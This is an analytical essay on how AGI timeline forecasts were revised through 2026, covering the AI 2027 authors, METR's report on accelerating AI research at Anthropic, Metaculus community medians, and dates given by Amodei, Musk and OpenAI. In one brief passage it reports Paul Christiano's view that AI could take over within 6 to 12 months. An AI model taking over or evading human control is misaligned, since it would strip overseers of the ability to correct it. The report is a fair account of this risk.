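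The November revision is more vulnerable to noise than the April one. Its biggest single source was a report on one company, covering a year of faster growth. The authors published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warned that their modelling might contain errors. If Anthropic's scores go back to rising at the old rate, the authors should lengthen their forecasts as readily as they shortened them.

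### Whether the new forecast can fail

The authors have changed their headline milestone again, from the Automated Coder to SAR. Automating research is harder than automating coding, so the change did not make the forecast safer. They still define AGI as TED-AI, so readers can compare the new forecast with those of 2025.

SAR will be difficult to score, though. No company is likely to have to choose publicly between its AI researchers and a team of the world's best humans, and the companies that hold the relevant evidence will have reasons to withhold it. People could still disagree in January 2028 about whether SAR had arrived. TED-AI should be easier to recognize because it could do all white-collar work. But a forecast between 35% and 65% can't be badly wrong at the end of 2027, because even someone who said 65% will have given a 35% chance to TED-AI not arriving.

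The slowdown condition is a more serious loophole because a slowdown is a real possibility. A conditional forecast is legitimate, like a bet that both sides agree to cancel if a match is rained off, and the authors adopted the condition in August, when no deadline was close. But Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. The *AI 2027* authors themselves want companies to pause.

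Assuming no substantial slowdown also raises the headline probability. Suppose SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it. The overall chance is then 48%, so a forecaster could describe the same view as "likely" or "slightly less likely than not". To test the forecast fairly, people need to agree on what counts as "substantial" before the end of 2027. Otherwise, if SAR hasn't arrived by then, someone could call a single delayed release a substantial slowdown and claim the forecast no longer applies.

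### The charge of late updating

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, thought the new forecasts were moving in the right direction but too late. METR's findings had not surprised him much. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had estimated in late September, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast. He was surprised that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speedup that year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

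Nine days later, Mowshowitz (2026) made the charge more bluntly in *Quickly, There's No Time*, writing that many of the revisions felt to him like "people fixing their failure to update previously". He asked what those people had expected METR to find. He also worried that some people were now overreacting, and he put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

There was a reasonable case for waiting. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it an interest in impressing investors. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but the cause was reasoning models, which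 did not necessarily mean that AI was speeding up research. Todd weighed the evidence that spring in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and thought it was too early to tell.

Independent confirmation is new evidence, so a large revision after METR's report can be rational. But by the conservation of expected evidence, forecasters who thought confirmation was likely should have revised their forecasts part of the way before it came. In August, the *AI 2027* authors put the probability of a speedup of 1.7 below 4%, and Anthropic's September estimate should have raised that figure. Mowshowitz's criticism of their last few weeks of waiting is therefore reasonable, but it is weaker against their August forecast.

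### Greenblatt, Christiano and Patel

Greenblatt lengthened his timeline in August 2025, then shortened it in 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he expected faster progress that year and said he had underestimated AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. He had thought it would be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it now seemed about 20 times as long, and he thought more than 100 times was plausible. On typical tasks inside AI companies, however, the horizon was a half to a third as long as on METR's.

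This is a good example of an honest reversal because Greenblatt stated his old expectation, his new estimate and the size of his error. Even after shortening his timeline, he missed again, expecting much less acceleration than METR reported.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave three days of talks after the METR report. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano predicted very rapid progress soon and thought AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel's date is for something he expects to happen, so it isn't directly comparable to Christiano's warning about what could happen.

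### From automated research to AGI

Some researchers accept that AI is speeding up AI research but doubt that AGI will follow as quickly as the *AI 2027* authors expect. The authors' forecast depends heavily on that speed. If SAR has a 75% chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, TED-AI must follow within the same year in two-thirds of the cases where SAR arrives.

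In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards the early automation of AI research, because AI was already better at it than he had realized and was improving faster. He updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after automation. More AI labour had apparently doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of computing power, which counts against the view that compute is already a tight limit, though it could still become one later. Even without an explosion, he expects automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

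Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he is less comfortable with that position. People with long timelines often argue that AI will need data from outside AI research to match experts in other fields, and that this data will take time to collect. METR studied only AI research, so its report gives them no reason to abandon that argument.

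He also disputes the cause of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but he thinks an increase in compute for experiments is a likely cause. If he is right, AI contributed less to the acceleration than METR guessed, and Cotra's estimate of a tenfold increase in labour is too high. Davidson's evidence against a compute bottleneck would also be weaker, because Davidson assumes that only labour has accelerated. Figures for Anthropic's experiment compute over the past two years would help show whether he is right.

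## Metaculus and the moving community median

On Metaculus, volunteers forecast world events and receive scores for accuracy. The site has run two questions about AGI since 2020. In 2025, the combined forecast on the harder question moved to a later date, and in 2026 it moved to a much earlier one, as the *AI 2027* authors' dates did. Those authors gave reasons for each of their revisions, but about 1,900 people have contributed to the Metaculus forecast, and nothing requires them to explain a change.

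When a Metaculus question asks for a date, each forecaster assigns probabilities to the possible dates. Metaculus combines these forecasts into a "community prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The site publishes the date by which the combined probability reaches 50%, often with the 25% and 75% dates.

### The eight conditions

Metaculus opened the question *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) in January 2020. It asks when a single AI system will meet four conditions that a typical college-educated person could meet easily. In August, Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) set four harder conditions that at least some humans can meet.

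| Question | Condition | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a program from a person in typed conversation | Probably met |
| Weakly general | Score at least 90% on a robust Winograd test, which asks what the pronouns in tricky sentences refer to | Met |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics exam, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Score met, training limit disputed |
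| Weakly general | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play | No accepted demonstration |
| General | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges set out to unmask the machine | No accepted demonstration |
| General | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions, given suitable robot hardware | Unmet |
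| General | Average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects | Met |
| General | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS coding benchmark at the first attempt | Probably within reach, but companies rarely report scores |

Both questions also require the system to be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress during a game. A company therefore can't qualify by bundling four specialist programs together. Either a public demonstration or a confident, credible statement from the developers that an existing system can do everything on the list would settle each question. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. The official date is the day somebody first described the system and its abilities in public, which could be long before the vote.

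In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, counted three of the four weaker conditions as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd test and GPT-4 the exam, which left only the Atari game. The conditions require one unified system, and he named three separate models, although a current model could presumably do all three. GPT-4 also may not have met the exam condition. It scored high enough, but outsiders cannot check how many SAT exams its training data contained, and data taken from much of the internet probably includes more than ten. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against it because of the Atari game and the requirement for a unified system.

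The model car is the clearest gap on the harder list. In July, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 466* that most robots outside industrial settings are still brittle and generalize poorly, though he reported that Anthropic's models had become better at robotics without any concerted effort. Passing the two-hour Turing test would require a system built to pass as human, because an ordinary chatbot refuses some requests in a way that immediately reveals that it is an AI.

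### Six years of medians

The dates below come from archived copies of Metaculus pages, some kept by Longterm Wiki, and from figures that 80,000 Hours and The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported at the time.

| When recorded | General AI | Weakly general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | – | 2050 |
| 2022 | Mid-2057 | October 2042 |
| 2023 | October 2031 | January 2026 |
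| Stored around the start of 2025, possibly older | 4 April 2030 | 11 December 2026 |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | – |
| July 2025 | – | 2 May 2027 |
| 13 October 2025 | October 2033 | 15 August 2027 |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | 17 October 2027 |
| End of 2025 | November 2033 | – |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | – |
| 20 March 2026 | August 2032 | 11 April 2028 |
| 26 October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | 3 September 2027 |
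| Early December 2026 | 15 April 2030 | – |

The fourth row is uncertain because websites sometimes store a page that is already out of date. The copy with the April 2030 median had 1,499 forecasters, while the question had about 1,800 by October 2025. Its median also conflicts with the July 2031 figure that 80,000 Hours gives for the start of 2025. The copy may well date from 2024.

Small movements in the community median mean little. The median date for general AI moved four months earlier in the second half of October 2025, then five months later by the end of the year. The larger movements are clearer. The median date was six and a half years away at the start of 2025, nearly eight years away at the end of that year, and less than three and a half years away in December 2026.

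In 2023 the Metaculus community's median date for weakly general AI was January 2026, and the question was still open in late October 2026. A single missed median is weak evidence against any forecaster. But readers can use the community's later forecasts on the same question to check how much of the median's shift to later dates came simply from time passing without such an AI arriving.

In July 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 28 December 2025, 50% by 2 May 2027 and 75% by 9 May 2030. When 2025 ended without it, the new median should have been the date at which the old forecast reached 62.5%, halfway through the remaining 75 percentage points. A straight line between the 50% and 75% dates puts this in November 2028, and a curve that flattens out would put it somewhat earlier. The actual median in March 2026 was 11 April 2028. The passage of time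 is therefore enough to explain the delay of almost a year, without any bad news about AI or evasion by forecasters.

The same calculation does not explain the general question's move in 2025, when the median shifted by two years and four months. If forecasters had given general AI a 5% chance of arriving that year, its failure to arrive should have moved the median by less than a year.

### The swing of 2025 and its reversal

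80,000 Hours treats the general median as a fair reflection of the mood in the AI industry, and has tried to explain why that mood changed. In early 2025, people were excited about reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies had trained them on mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, and many people hoped the skill would carry over to messier work. It mostly didn't; the models became much better at mathematics but could not suddenly book a flight or organize an event. A senior employee at one AI company said this had lengthened his timeline because it closed off one route to unexpectedly fast progress.

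The amount of computing power that reasoning models needed was another disappointment. More than two-thirds of their improvement came from giving them longer to think. Companies could increase thinking time from nothing to a minute, but the world did not have enough chips to increase it to ten or a hundred minutes in ordinary use. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind these models, was also very inefficient. A model might write hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only whether the final answer was right. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that this training might use computing power one-millionth as efficiently as earlier training did. Both limits suggested that the gains of 2024 and 2025 would be hard to repeat.

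Older doubts also returned. AI tools impressed people in demonstrations but changed little in most workplaces, and they did not learn on the job as a new employee does.

80,000 Hours admitted in January 2026 that it was not very confident in this explanation, because AI companies had run into diminishing returns several times before and had found something else to scale up each time. In February it added an update because experts were shortening their timelines again. Anthropic and OpenAI had released major coding models on the same day, and Anthropic's coding agent had become popular even with non-programmers. The update also weakened two earlier arguments. Epoch AI had pointed out that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year, and Ord's estimate relied on limited data from early reasoning models.

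The organisation thought opinion had probably overshot in both directions. It did not know whether the technology was improving faster or had just become useful enough for people to adopt widely.

This is a reasonable account of what people in the industry were thinking, but it fits the Metaculus figures only loosely. According to 80,000 Hours, opinion had "done a full 180°" by February, when the general median was only seven months earlier than at the end of 2025. Most of the fall came later. The median dropped by 21 months between late March and late October, and by another seven in the following six weeks, a period that included METR's report on Anthropic.

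Metaculus lets users list "key factors" for a question. In December 2026, the list for *When will the first general AI system be devised* included the *AI 2027* team's November update as a factor that hastens AGI. This hints at what forecasters had read, but the lists are a poor guide to their reasoning. An item on the weakly general AI question concerns an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna. The page for the first general AI system lists a collapse in AI funding as hastening AGI and more reliable AI agents as delaying it, and both are probably backwards.

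The community median does badly on one of the checks that apply to individual forecasters. The record doesn't show what evidence led to a revision, so nobody can tell whether the revision was the right size for that evidence.

### Predictable moves

From 2020 to 2023 the medians fell by decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AGI could destroy humanity, complained that Metaculus forecasters kept updating in "excruciatingly predictable directions". If he was right, they violated conservation of expected evidence, because anyone who can foresee a revision should make it immediately. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a forum post from May 2022, replied that Yudkowsky had not published a forecast that anyone could score, so nobody could tell whether he had been ahead of the Metaculus forecasters.

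Lewis (2023) argues in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that a long run of revisions in one direction can be rational if a small chance of a large move the other way balances them. This defence works better for revisions to later dates than for revisions to earlier ones, because each quiet year should push a median later, yet the medians moved earlier from 2020 to 2023. Forecasters could still have been rational if they saw a small chance of an enormous disappointment, such as a discovery that language models had reached their limit, but there is no record of whether they did.

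The fall was also less steady than Yudkowsky's complaint suggests. At one point in July 2022 the general median was June 2036, and by September it was July 2043. One Metaculus user had given an 80% chance that the median would move five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would move five years later in the same period. Both moves happened. That user also conceded that the medians drift predictably, even after allowing for lopsided odds, and blamed a lack of attention. The site has thousands of questions that need regular updates, and almost all the forecasters are unpaid. If so, Yudkowsky had found a real fault in the crowd's forecast, but it was caused by neglect rather than an effort to avoid being wrong.

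Median dates can also make a change of opinion look larger than it was. On 30 October 2025, the Metaculus community gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by October 2028, 50% by June 2033 and 75% by June 2045. On 26 October 2026, the dates for the same probabilities were March 2028, November 2030 and October 2036.

| General AI arrives by | Chance given in October 2025 | Chance given in October 2026 | Strength of evidence needed |
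|---|---|---|---|
| June 2033 | 50% | just over 60% | about 1.6 to one |
| October 2036 | just under 60% | 75% | about two to one |

The approximate figures are interpolations between the published dates. The median moved 31 months earlier, a shift that even weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of less than two to one, would justify. A year of somewhat faster AI progress than expected could easily provide that. The more important change was that the 75% date moved nearly nine years earlier, which means the community had come to consider a long delay much less likely.

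### A different crowd

A community median can move because different people are answering, even if no one changes their forecast. If 60 forecasters say 2040 and 40 say 2030, the median is 2040. If another 30 people join and all say 2030, the median becomes 2030.

Changes in who was forecasting probably matter a great deal for the early part of the record. The Decoder reported that the weakly general question had about 20 forecasters at first and 747 by 2023. Nearly all of the 2023 forecasters had therefore joined after early 2020, so the fall in the median from 2050 to 2026 compares two largely different groups. The newcomers may have had better information, or they may have joined because ChatGPT had excited them, and the median doesn't show which.

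New members are a less likely explanation for 2026, since the number of people who had forecast on the general question rose only from about 1,800 to 1,900. But the weighting can move the median even if nobody joins or changes a forecast. Suppose five forecasters give the dates 2028, 2030, 2035, 2040 and 2050. With equal weights, the median is 2035. If the last two stop visiting the site and each one's weight drops to a quarter of that of each other forecaster, the first two hold 2 of the 3.5 units of total weight, and the median falls to 2030. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to keep checking a question about it, especially after striking news, so this effect could favour earlier dates.

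Metaculus has tried to reduce the problem with a button, introduced in *Now you can reaffirm your predictions*, that lets forecasters renew an old prediction without changing it. The button helps people who still hold the same view keep their weight in the median, but only if they use it.

Following the same individuals over time avoids the problem. In April 2026, a year after *AI 2027* came out, one forecaster charted the dates of people who had published at least two AGI forecasts that gave specific years, included some indication of uncertainty and used broadly similar definitions. Most of them shortened their timelines in 2023 and 2024, though a few, such as the economist Tamay Besiroglu, did not. During 2025 most moved their dates later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised between January and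 April 2026 chose an earlier date, including the forecaster who made the chart.

The individuals therefore moved in the same directions as the Metaculus median, which makes it unlikely that changes in who was forecasting explain the whole swing. But the chart is limited evidence. Its maker rounded the forecasts to four dates, estimated many of the ranges, and admitted being generous about what counted as AGI, so some people had used different definitions at different times. The chart covers people who publish forecasts, and those who revise publicly may be the ones most impressed by recent news, since anyone who saw the same news in early 2026 and found no reason to move would not appear among the revisions. The people on the chart also read one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters.

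Metaculus's general record is also of little help in judging how far to trust either AGI median. One tally of the site's resolved questions included 1,710 that could be scored at the time of resolution, but only eight with a forecast from five years earlier.

### Where written criteria help, and where they fail

A major advantage of Metaculus is that its forecasters cannot redefine AGI when a date passes. Someone who expected weakly general AI by January 2026 might now feel that it has arrived, or that the Atari game was a silly test, but the question stays open until a system meets the written conditions. Metaculus strongly discourages changing a question after it opens, because people have already forecast on the original wording.

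Even so, the question's wording has changed slightly. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* mirrors the Metaculus question and appears to use an older version of its text, which required at least 75% in every subject of the knowledge test as well as a 90% average. The March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* includes only the average. The Metaculus question also refers to a "circa-2021" model car even though it opened in August 2020, so somebody probably edited that condition too. These changes are too small to explain years of movement in the median, but they slightly alter what the older forecasts were about.

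A more serious weakness is that the conditions can differ from what people mean by AGI. By late 2026 AI could complete programming tasks that take a person a week, but the question about "weakly general" AI remained open, apparently because two results were missing, one on a video game and one on an exam with clean training data. No company has much to gain from running either test. The conditions may also be too easy, because all the tasks on both lists are short. Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the system settling the general question will not deserve to be called AGI, although only seven people had traded on it and the market's creator will decide the answer.

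Some forecasters may not be answering the written question. In October 2026 the community's median for the gap between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI was 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that would put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Medians do not strictly add up this way, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question. A forecaster could also believe that an AI will surpass humans at all intellectual work before any robot can build the model Ferrari. But it is at least as likely that many people read "weak AGI" in the title and forecast their own idea of it.

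On 26 October 2026, the 25% date in the weakly general forecast was 23 September, more than a month in the past. Some of that probability must belong to people who had not updated their forecasts for a long time. The rest may come from people who think an existing system already qualifies, since the official date is when somebody first described the system, not when the judges accept it. A later ruling could therefore decide that weakly general AI arrived in a year when forecasters thought it had not, and some predictions that had seemed too early would turn out to have been too late.

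## Dates announced by AI company leaders

Unlike Metaculus forecasters, who answer a written question that hardly changes, the leaders of AI companies choose their own wording and may change it a few months later. They can also see unreleased models, and they gain or lose money depending on what others expect of AI. Anthropic, Elon Musk and OpenAI have all attached dates to something like AGI.

### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

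In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "powerful AI", his term for roughly what others call AGI, "could come as early as 2026", though it might take much longer. He described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could do anything a person can do through a computer and work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, which Amodei called "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

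Anthropic stated the date more confidently in March 2025, when it sent policy recommendations to the White House. On its website, Anthropic cited Amodei's essay and wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In the formal submission, Anthropic (2025) was more cautious about the date, writing that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". But it also wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

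These sentences imply quite different probabilities. In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt compared them in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He read "we expect" as a chance above 50%, while "could" might mean only about 25%. He settled on about 50% for early 2027, and thought the sentence about the administration implied perhaps 80% by January 2029. The deadline is also unclear, since "early 2027" ends by the middle of the year but "2027" ends in December. Anthropic could defend a miss in July 2027 by pointing to the weaker sentence, so it would help if the company said now which one it stands by.

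### Greenblatt's test

Greenblatt turned the description into three things that powerful AI should be able to do: automate AI research almost completely, automate the remote part of scientific research at most companies in most relevant fields, and automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously cannot do any of these by the start of July 2027, he will count the prediction as false. He thought automation of AI research would be the easiest to judge, at least for people inside the companies.

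He did not want to wait until then, and Anthropic had published almost no interim predictions, so he worked out what 2026 would have to look like for powerful AI to arrive in March 2027. He took the timeline in *AI 2027*, allowed for reality being about four months behind it, and shortened the remaining timeline to around 60% of its length.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do inside an AI company |
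|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | The starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually completes tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Usually completes tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | – | Automates research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | Automates AI research |

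Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. He expected December 2026 to look like the March 2026 row, because METR's trend pointed to a 16-hour time horizon by the end of the year, and he guessed that horizons on companies' own tasks were about half as long as on METR's. METR also compares AI with good engineers, whereas full automation requires beating the best ones at the hardest tasks. He expected AI to still lack a long tail of skills that would be hard to train. He didn't think partial automation would close the gap quickly, because he estimated that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. He thought powerful AI might still be one to four years away even after AI had automated engineering.

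He had some sympathy for the objection that AI agents could barely do software engineering eighteen months earlier, so another eighteen months might be enough to automate it. This made him less sure of the trends. But he thought that even if AI automated engineering by the end of 2026, powerful AI by early 2027 would still be less likely than not.

### Where the prediction stands in December 2026

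The forecast window has begun, and progress so far falls between the two forecasts. METR's latest time horizon is about a working week, well beyond the 16 hours Greenblatt had extrapolated. If horizons on company tasks are still a half to a third as long, as he later estimated, AI can now usually complete company tasks that take people about two working days. That is ahead of what he expected but far behind the schedule Anthropic's date requires, under which AI would be automating research engineering this month.

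Greenblatt had written in advance that, in this case, he should shorten his timeline and Anthropic should probably lengthen its own. He has since shortened his. In the spring, Redwood Research published his new estimate of the probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, which had risen from around 15% to a bit below 30%.

Greenblatt gave a 94% chance that the window would close without powerful AI. If it does, the result will favour his forecast over a 50% forecast by a little less than two to one. If Anthropic meant only a 25% chance of powerful AI arriving in time, the ratio falls to about 1.25 to one. An arrival in time would favour a 50% forecast over his by more than eight to one. Greenblatt agrees that one miss should not count for much, but he wants Anthropic to admit a miss and publish what it expects next.

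### A window that moves

Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI has moved later since his 2024 essay, which put it at the start of 2026. In January 2026, he cited that essay, by then fifteen months old, when he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further. This wording moved the earliest date to January 2027. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws, the regular gains from adding computing power, held for "only a year or two longer", which moved the earliest date to mid-2027. In the 20 months after the 2024 essay, the earliest date moved back by about 18 months.

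Amodei's earliest date has slipped, so his forecast looks as if it always stays the same distance away. But he also seems to have become more confident, since the 2024 essay described what could happen and the June essay described what was likely. Both changes are compatible with encouraging news and a forecast spread over a range of dates, but he has not published enough probabilities for anyone to check.

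In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published as *We are near the end of the exponential*, Amodei gave a "country of geniuses" a 90% chance of arriving within ten years. He also had a "hunch", which he called more like 50/50, that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three. He recalled having forecast 2026 or maybe 2027, said he would not be surprised to be off by a year or two, and said the technology did not exist yet. This is a reasonable forecast with a long tail, and it is much less definite than the "we expect" on his company's website.

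His forecasts include conditions that could later be used to excuse a missed date. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as writing that, if the exponential continues, AI "cannot possibly" be more than a few years from beating people at essentially everything. If AI has not done so by 2030, someone could defend the forecast by concluding that the exponential stopped. That defence would be fair only if growth in an independent measure, such as benchmark scores or computing power, had also slowed.

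In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in "three to six months" and might write essentially all of it within a year. Greenblatt judged in November that the 90% prediction had not come true, though he found the case complicated. Amodei told Patel that it had come true at Anthropic and for many of its customers, and that critics had mistaken it for a prediction about engineers losing their jobs. He is right that lines of code and jobs are very different measures. But most listeners would have taken the original prediction to apply more widely than "at some places", a restriction he added after the date had passed.

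### Musk's "next year"

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has given more dates than most. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reports that his April 2024 date was earlier than his previous forecast. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) presents his one-line answer from May 2024 alongside a Business Insider report of what he told xAI's staff in 2025. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Predicts AI Will Outpace Human Intelligence by 2026* (2026) quotes his January 2026 statement at the World Economic Forum in Davos. His latest prediction appears in Jin's (2026) article for the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* [AI will surpass humans in all areas by the end of 2027].

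| When stated | What Musk predicted | Date given | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human", probably | Around the end of 2025 | 20 months |
| May 2024 | AGI | "Next year" | Up to 19 months |
| December 2025 | AGI at xAI, possibly | As soon as 2026 | Up to 12 months |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than any human, which "might" happen | End of 2026 | 11 months |
| August 2026 | AI superhuman at "anything digital" | End of 2027 | 16 months |
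| September 2026 | AI ahead of people in all fields | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | 15 to 27 months |

The 2025 dates have passed without the predicted event, and the 2026 date has less than four weeks left. None of the later statements in the table mentions the earlier misses. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) says that Musk "quietly" pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027 and ignored two offers of a million-dollar bet. Marcus slightly overstates how similar the two predictions are. An AI could be smarter than any one person and still fail at some digital work, so the August target is probably harder. Musk could say that his January prediction still stands, though it commits him to little because he said only "might".

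From April 2024 to August 2026, 28 months passed and Musk's predicted date moved by about 24 months. He could make these forecasts honestly if he believed AGI had a constant chance of arriving, as in the example of the radioactive atom. If his median was always 18 months away, the chance of AGI not arriving in the 32 months from April 2024 to December 2026 would be about 29%. For someone whose median was always ten years away, it would be about 83%. The wait is therefore nearly three times as likely under the slower forecast, and Musk would need about equally strong evidence for an earlier arrival to keep his median 18 months away.

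Such news may exist, given how fast AI improved in 2026, but Musk has not shown how it offsets the misses. In April 2024 he argued that the computing hardware devoted to AI was growing at least tenfold a year. He already relied on that growth for his original date, so he cannot count it again as a new reason. He has handled these revisions worse than anyone else in this account, whatever happens in 2027.

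### OpenAI's definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its agreements with Microsoft, its largest early backer, originally gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology but not to AGI, so a great deal of money depended on when OpenAI's board decided that AGI had arrived. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had agreed to define AGI as OpenAI systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profit.

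A prediction such as "OpenAI will reach AGI by 2029" could easily be true under the charter's definition and false under the contract's, or the reverse. A company could build a system that outperforms most workers but earn very little from it because rivals sell something similar, or it could make $100 billion from a popular assistant that replaces few workers.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so, so OpenAI stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one. A new deal six months later removed these incentives. The payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032 (OpenAI, 2026). The Decoder reported that the AGI clause was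 gone.

In January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". In February he called the term weakly defined, and in August, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, he told CNBC that it was "not a super useful term" because people and companies used it to mean different things.

That October, OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and an intern-level research assistant by September 2026. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said that OpenAI was sharing its internal planning and "may be quite wrong" about the dates. Greenblatt noted that it was unclear how much this was a prediction and how much an ambition. The difference matters because a company can sensibly aim for something it gives a 30% chance, and missing such a goal is not evidence of bad forecasting.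 The interim goal helps people judge progress before 2028, but "intern" is vague enough that a company could declare success with a fairly ordinary coding agent.

### Clarification or retreat

Altman's complaint about the term "AGI" is correct, and forecasters on all sides share it. An automated AI researcher is easier to picture than AGI, and its date is specific. OpenAI had no official AGI date to escape by changing its vocabulary, since Greenblatt knew of no AI company except Anthropic with an official AGI timeline.

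OpenAI's charter also attached an obligation to AGI. The company promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. The charter's example of "close" was a better-than-even chance of success within two years, which is not far from what Amodei now forecasts for Anthropic. If AGI no longer has a definite meaning, nobody can say when that promise applies. The new Microsoft deal also ended the only arrangement that would have required outside experts to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

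The change made OpenAI's forecast clearer but the company less accountable. OpenAI could have stayed accountable by publishing the old definition beside the new goal and stating what result would satisfy each. Dropping the word from the contract probably has little to do with timelines, since a company would want predictable payments whether it expected AGI next year or in 2050.

Altman has also openly revised a forecast. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence might come in "a few thousand days", which could easily mean the 2030s. Marcus quotes a September 2026 interview in which Altman said that a year earlier he had not thought AI was on a short-term path to superintelligence, but that it now might be. Altman gave no new date or probability. Marcus found the statement hard to reconcile with Altman's claims that GPT-5 matched people with doctorates. The two claims are compatible,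 because a system can answer questions like an expert without surpassing all experts.

### Motives, and the companies' side

Short timelines help AI companies raise money and recruit researchers who want to work on something historic. The Business Insider article that reported Musk's 2026 date also said he told staff that xAI could count on $20 billion to $30 billion a year in funding. Marcus argues that Musk's errors nearly always favour his share prices. Anthropic made its prediction in a document that asked the government for tighter export controls on chips and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, and both requests seem more urgent if powerful AI is close.

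A company leader's wish to attract investors makes an announced date weaker evidence. Suppose a chief executive would announce a date within three years 90% of the time if AGI were near, and 60% of the time if it were far off. A listener who thought there was a 50% chance that AGI was near should then raise that to only 60% after hearing the announcement. To show that a date is wrong, a critic needs evidence about AI, not just about the leader's motive. The wish for investors also changes little from year to year, so it better explains why a company's dates are always early than why one of them moved.

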